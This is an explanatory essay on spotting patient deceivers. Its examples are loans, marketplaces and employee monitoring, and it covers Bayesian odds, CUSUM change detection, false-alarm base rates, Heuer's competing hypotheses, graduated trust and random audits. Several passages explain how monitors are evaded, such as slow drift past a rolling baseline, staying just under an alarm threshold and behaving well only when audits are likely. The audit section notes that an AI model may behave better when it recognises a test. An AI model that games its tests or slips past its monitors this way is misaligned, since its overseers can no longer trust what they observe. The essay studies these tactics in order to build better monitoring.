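The value of a repayment is only a rough guide to how strongly it indicates that the borrower is honest. That depends mainly on the share of deceivers who would have kept the money. The table uses invented figures for this share and starts from the earlier odds of 90 to 1 that the borrower is honest rather than a patient deceiver.

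| Loan repaid | Deceivers who would have kept it | Likelihood ratio for honesty | New odds of honesty against deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 1% | 1.01 | 91 to 1 |
| £200 | 20% | 1.25 | 113 to 1 |
| £1,000 | 60% | 2.5 | 225 to 1 |

More repayments of £20 would add little evidence, so the lender has to risk more money to get stronger evidence. On these figures, the lender would lose about £6.60 on average to deceivers with a £1,000 test loan. The lender would learn much less from the test if the borrower knew that a £2,000 loan came next, because more deceivers would then repay the £1,000 and wait for the larger loan.

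### Predicting by situation

*ReputationPro* (2013) criticises systems that give each seller a single trust value, because the value stays the same whatever the buyer is buying. A seller may have an excellent record with phone cases and none with laptops. The paper proposes that trust should depend on the upcoming transaction as well as on past ones. This approach would also suit people's if-then patterns of behaviour.

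Judging a record separately for each kind of transaction leaves less evidence for each prediction. Suppose a seller has made 200 sales without cheating, spread evenly over ten product categories and five price bands. A seller who cheated on more than 1.5 per cent of sales would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record that long. But each combination of category and price band contains only four sales, and by the same standard, four clean sales rule out only cheating rates above 53 per cent.

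The borrower had no record with large loans. A lender could estimate the risk from how often other people with clean records on small loans defaulted on their first large one. A bank or marketplace may have enough cases to do this, though a colleague almost certainly does not. The estimate would become outdated if deceivers learned which kinds of record earned large loans.

### Forgetting old evidence and detecting change

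A monitor can also give recent acts more weight. Suppose it updates a score after each act by taking 90 per cent of the old score and adding 0.1 if the act was good. After 200 good acts, an agent starts behaving badly half the time. On average, the score falls below 0.75 after seven more acts, while a plain average of the whole record would take 200 more to reach 0.75.

But a monitor that quickly discounts old good behaviour also quickly discounts old bad behaviour. One bad act lowers a perfect score to 0.9, and 22 good acts bring it back above 0.99. A cheat can exploit this by behaving well until the score recovers and then cheating again. The monitor could discount good acts faster than bad ones, but then honest people's mistakes would count against them for longer.

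Statisticians have a more sensitive way to detect a lasting change, the cumulative-sum rule, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The monitor keeps a running total S and updates it after each observation x:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

The allowance k lies between the normal level and the level that would cause concern. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Because S never falls below zero, a long good record cannot push it so low that a later change goes unnoticed.

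Suppose a seller normally receives two complaints per 100 orders each week, and four would cause concern. Let k be 3 and h be 4. In this invented example, the seller starts sending worse goods in week 7.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

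The alarm comes in week 10, though no single week looks alarming. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the real one. A seller who knew the rule could keep complaints at exactly three a week, 50% above normal, without ever raising the total.

The rule suits sellers who gradually let their service get worse. It would not have helped the lender, because the borrower's total would have stayed at zero until he disappeared. Cuevas and Christin's results from darknet markets also call for caution, because measuring changes in a vendor's business did not improve their predictions of who would leave.

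### The baseline dilemma

Any method for detecting change needs a baseline. If the baseline updates, the monitor can come to treat a slow drift towards harmful behaviour as normal, but if the baseline stays fixed, the monitor will raise alarms about harmless changes.

Suppose an employee normally opens 100 client files a day, and a monitor raises an alarm when a day's total is more than 50 per cent above the average of the previous 30 days. An employee who opens 1 per cent more files each day will reach 1,000 a day after about 232 days. The monitor will never raise an alarm, because each day's total is only about 16 per cent above the recent average. Conditioning works in the same way, as in Byford's account of the slowly strengthened radar jamming before the escape from Brest.

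With a fixed baseline of 100 files, the monitor would raise an alarm after 41 days. But it would also raise one every day if the firm gave an honest employee twice as many clients. Supervisors would soon learn to ignore the alarms, a problem known as the cry-wolf effect.

The firm can reduce the problem by using both baselines. The 30-day average would catch sudden jumps, and a second monitor would compare that average with the last level a supervisor had reviewed. If the average had risen by half, the supervisor would approve a new level only after finding a reason for the rise. Comparing employees with colleagues in similar jobs would also help, because a busy season affects everyone. The supervisor still has to check the reason, because an employee who says a client asked for more work may have prepared that excuse months before.

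### One betrayal in 10,000

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when betrayal is rare. Suppose one act in 10,000 is a betrayal and a monitor catches 99 of the 100 betrayals in a million acts. The table shows how the likelihood that an alarm is correct depends on how often the monitor flags honest acts.

| Honest acts wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
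|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

If one act in 10,000 is a betrayal, a monitor that correctly classifies 99 per cent of honest acts and 99 per cent of betrayals will still be wrong in about 99 of every 100 alarms. Reducing that share requires flagging fewer honest acts, because catching the remaining 1 per cent of betrayals would barely change it.

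The share of a lie detector's flags that are right can depend heavily on how common lies are. In one test of the detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues tried in Diplomacy, 8 per cent of the messages were lies and 95 per cent of the flags were right. If the detector caught lies and raised false alarms at the same rates on a million messages with only 100 lies, it would catch about 24 lies and raise about 1,090 false alarms, so only about 2 per cent of its flags would be right. This estimate is rough because it rests on the single false alarm in that test.

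A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. Suppose another monitor with the same accuracy examines the 10,098 acts flagged in the first row of the table. It will flag about 98 betrayals and 100 honest acts, raising the chance that a flagged act is a betrayal from 1 to about 50 per cent. But if both monitors use the same record and make the same mistakes, the second will repeat every false alarm.

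### Evidence from other channels

The physicist R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, relied on this kind of independence. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, he compares an intelligence service to a brain that receives information through sight, sound, smell and touch. He advises opening as many channels as possible, so that an opponent will probably fail to block at least one. He also advises making each channel sophisticated, so that a false signal is unlikely to match a genuine one in every detail.

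Jones used a second channel to correct experts in his own work. British specialists expected the warhead of the German V-2 rocket to weigh between 5 and 10 tons. From decrypted German messages about trials in Poland, Jones worked out that it weighed no more than one ton. In another case, British chemical warfare experts dismissed reports that Germany had nerve gas, probably because the materials were unfamiliar to them. Jones concluded that an intelligence service should treat expert opinion as one more channel and investigate it when it conflicts with the others.

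Counting channels can mislead if they share a source. Three officers in Moscow who read messages from the same captured radio had only one channel. Channels can also all miss the same fact. None of Madoff's statements, payouts or clean SEC examinations depended on whether he had bought any shares.

Heuer wrote in 1981 that better technical collection had helped American intelligence answer specific, limited questions but had done little to improve its estimates of other countries' intentions. A lender can apply this by asking questions with checkable answers, such as whether the borrower has handed in his notice at work, which is easier to find out than whether he is honest.

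Motive and capability provide evidence that does not depend on someone's track record. The Diplomacy detector did well partly because it estimated what a player would gain by breaking a promise. An employer can list what each employee could take, and how quickly, without judging anyone's character. Motive is weak evidence of intent, because most people who could profit from theft do not steal, but it shows where to put checks. Observers can also misjudge what capability an opponent needs to attack, as the Israelis did before the 1973 war.

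### Testing rival explanations

Evidence from several channels still needs interpreting, and people tend to ask only whether it fits the explanation they already favour. Analysis of competing hypotheses is a method for avoiding this. As Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describes it, an analyst:

1. lists the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different views
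2. lists the evidence and arguments for and against each, including expected evidence that is missing
3. draws up a table and works out which items help to distinguish the hypotheses
4. reconsiders the hypotheses and removes items that do not help
5. tries to disprove each hypothesis and ranks them by likelihood
6. checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading
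7. reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, not just the favourite
8. names future events that would show that the conclusion was wrong

Heuer warns against dropping the possibility of deception merely because no evidence supports it, since a good deceiver would leave little evidence. But he also pointed out in 1981 that people can make almost any evidence fit a theory of deception. An analyst can respect both warnings by deciding in advance what would count against deception, such as the borrower offering his car as security.

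The borrower's case might produce this table:

| Evidence | Honest | Careless | Patient deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| He repaid ten small loans | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| He asks for £2,000 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| He has quietly given up his flat | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits |

An analyst who only counted the poor fits would rank deceit first, which could be wrong. After the request for £2,000, the odds were 9 to 1 in favour of honesty. If 5 per cent of honest borrowers and 25 per cent of deceivers have just given up their flats, learning that this borrower has done so lowers the odds to 1.8 to 1. The borrower is still probably honest, but a 36 per cent chance of deceit is a good reason to refuse an unsecured loan.

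Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out that the method departs from Bayes' theorem when the hypotheses start with very unequal probabilities. In a randomised experiment, they asked 50 British intelligence analysts to judge which of four tribes an imaginary detainee belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues. Half had just learned the method and had to use it.

| Measure | With the method | Without it |
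|---|---|---|
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between clues' rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The analysts were slightly less accurate with the method, though the difference could be due to chance. They were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but this did not improve their answers, perhaps partly because they were less likely to use the tribes' base rates. A simpler correction, adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterwards so that they added up to 100 per cent, reduced the average error by 35 per cent.

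The experiment did not test the detection of deception, because the analysts were told to assume that the detainee's answers were true. It also compared the method with something quite similar, since Dhami and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the untrained analysts drew up their own table. In another trial, training in the method made no difference to how 191 law students rated a suspect's guilt. The evidence supports listing the alternatives and asking what each item would look like under all of them, but not ranking the alternatives by counting contradictions.

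### Starting small

A lender can also make betrayal less attractive without knowing who the deceivers are. One way is to start with small loans and increase them gradually. The borrower's colleague started small but then went straight from £20 to £2,000, which gave a deceiver reason to repay the small loans and wait for a large one.

Kreps (2018), in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, an exploratory draft, works out how gradual the increase must be. Suppose behaving well once costs the deceiver 1 unit at full scale, and betrayal brings him B units. Both shrink in proportion when the scale is smaller. He can betray his partner only once, and a gain in the next period is worth a fraction d of the same gain now. If this period's scale is s and the next period's is t, he prefers to strike now rather than next period when

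s / t > dB / (B + 1)

The right-hand side gives the fastest increase that still leaves him no reason to wait. The table applies the formula with d at 0.9.

| Gain from betrayal (B) | Largest increase per step | Steps from £20 to £2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 12 |
| 10 | 22% | 23 |
| 100 | 12% | 40 |

If the loans grow more slowly than this, deceivers take the first £20 and the lender loses very little. But honest borrowers must wait through all the steps. Against very patient deceivers, the method becomes impractical. If d is 0.99 and good behaviour costs the deceiver almost nothing, the loans can grow by only about 1 per cent per step, and the lender needs more than 450 steps.

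The lender also has to keep to the schedule. Once the deceivers have taken their £20, the lender and the remaining borrowers would prefer to move to full-sized loans immediately. A deceiver who expects this will wait for a full-sized loan. Kreps suggests that a lender who deals with many borrowers might keep to a schedule to protect a reputation for doing so, but accepts that readers may doubt it.

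### Caps, audits and even stakes

A cap limits how much anyone can gain from one betrayal. If continued access to small loans is worth £5 a month to a borrower, and he values each month's benefit 1 per cent less than the previous month's, the access is worth about £500 to him. He would lose more than he gained by defaulting on a loan smaller than that. With a cap at that level, an honest person who needs £2,000 would have to offer security or go elsewhere.

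The cap has to apply to the total an agent can take before anyone notices. If a seller accepts five £40 orders a day and complaints take ten days to appear, buyers have £2,000 at risk even though no order is large. Holding payments until the goods arrive and sharing complaints faster both reduce this exposure.

Audits can deter betrayals that leave no visible trace. Suppose an agent gains G from an undetected betrayal and loses F if an audit catches it. The agent has no reason to betray if the chance of an audit is greater than

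G / (G + F)

If F is £1,000, a 2 per cent chance of an audit deters a theft of £20, but deterring a theft of £2,000 takes a 67 per cent chance. Auditors should therefore concentrate on high-stakes deals. If 100 deals in 10,000 are large, 100 random audits will cover one of them on average, while 100 audits targeted at large deals could cover them all.

Within each level of stakes, the monitor should choose which actions to audit at random, and only after the agent has acted. Otherwise the agent may behave well only when an audit is likely, just as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Audits deter only agents who will still be there to face the penalty, so they work better on an employee with a pension than on an anonymous seller.

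In some agreements, the parties can remove the key moment by keeping the stakes even throughout, as in the staged withdrawals that Axelrod recommends. If two armies withdraw in ten stages, for example, they should not leave all the artillery until the last stage. Similarly, a lender could pay out £2,000 for building work in twenty instalments of £100, checking what each had paid for before releasing the next.

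Stages that look equal may differ in value to the agent. For example, the last tenth of an army may guard the only road to the capital. The final stage is also a problem because neither side has later stages to lose. As in Selten's chain-store analysis, a party that expects betrayal at the end may see less reason to cooperate earlier. The agreement therefore works better if both sides still have something valuable to lose afterwards, such as continuing trade or a deposit that each gets back later.

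### What suspicion costs honest people

In the first row of the false-alarm table, the monitor flags 9,999 honest acts and 99 betrayals. If each investigation costs £200, including the harm to the person investigated, the total is about £2 million, or £20,400 for each betrayal caught. The monitor is worthwhile if catching a betrayal prevents a larger loss than that, provided an alarm leads only to an investigation. Dismissing everyone it flags would punish about 100 honest people for each guilty one.

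False alarms also affect some people more than others. Newcomers have short records, and people who change jobs, fall ill or look after relatives depart from their baselines for innocent reasons. A monitor can have a low average rate of false alarms and still repeatedly flag the same few people.

Excluding suspects also makes it harder to learn whether the suspicion was right. *A Reputation System for Marketplaces* found that a reputation system can become less accurate at identifying scammers because users stop dealing with them. An honest trader with a bad score then has no way to improve it. A marketplace could let traders with bad scores make small sales with the payment held back, which would limit the risk and produce new evidence.

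Jones recommended a principle of minimum trespass for intelligence work, which meant intruding on people's privacy and rights as little as possible. Rules that apply to everyone, such as holding all payments until delivery, intrude less than watching individuals and work without treating anyone as a suspect. But honest users all bear the cost. If holding a payment costs 1 per cent, the honest buyer or seller in a £2,000 deal pays £20 to guard against a few cheats.

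Checking the evidence for a claim can also be less hurtful than questioning the person who makes it, though it may not feel that way at first. In December 1943, the American chiefs of staff suspected that German deception had produced the British reports of the V-1 flying bomb. They agreed to help only if someone they chose could see all the evidence. Jones resented this, but the mathematician they sent, H. P. Robertson, was convinced within an hour. The two became close friends, and Robertson later acted as Jones's deputy on the V-weapons.
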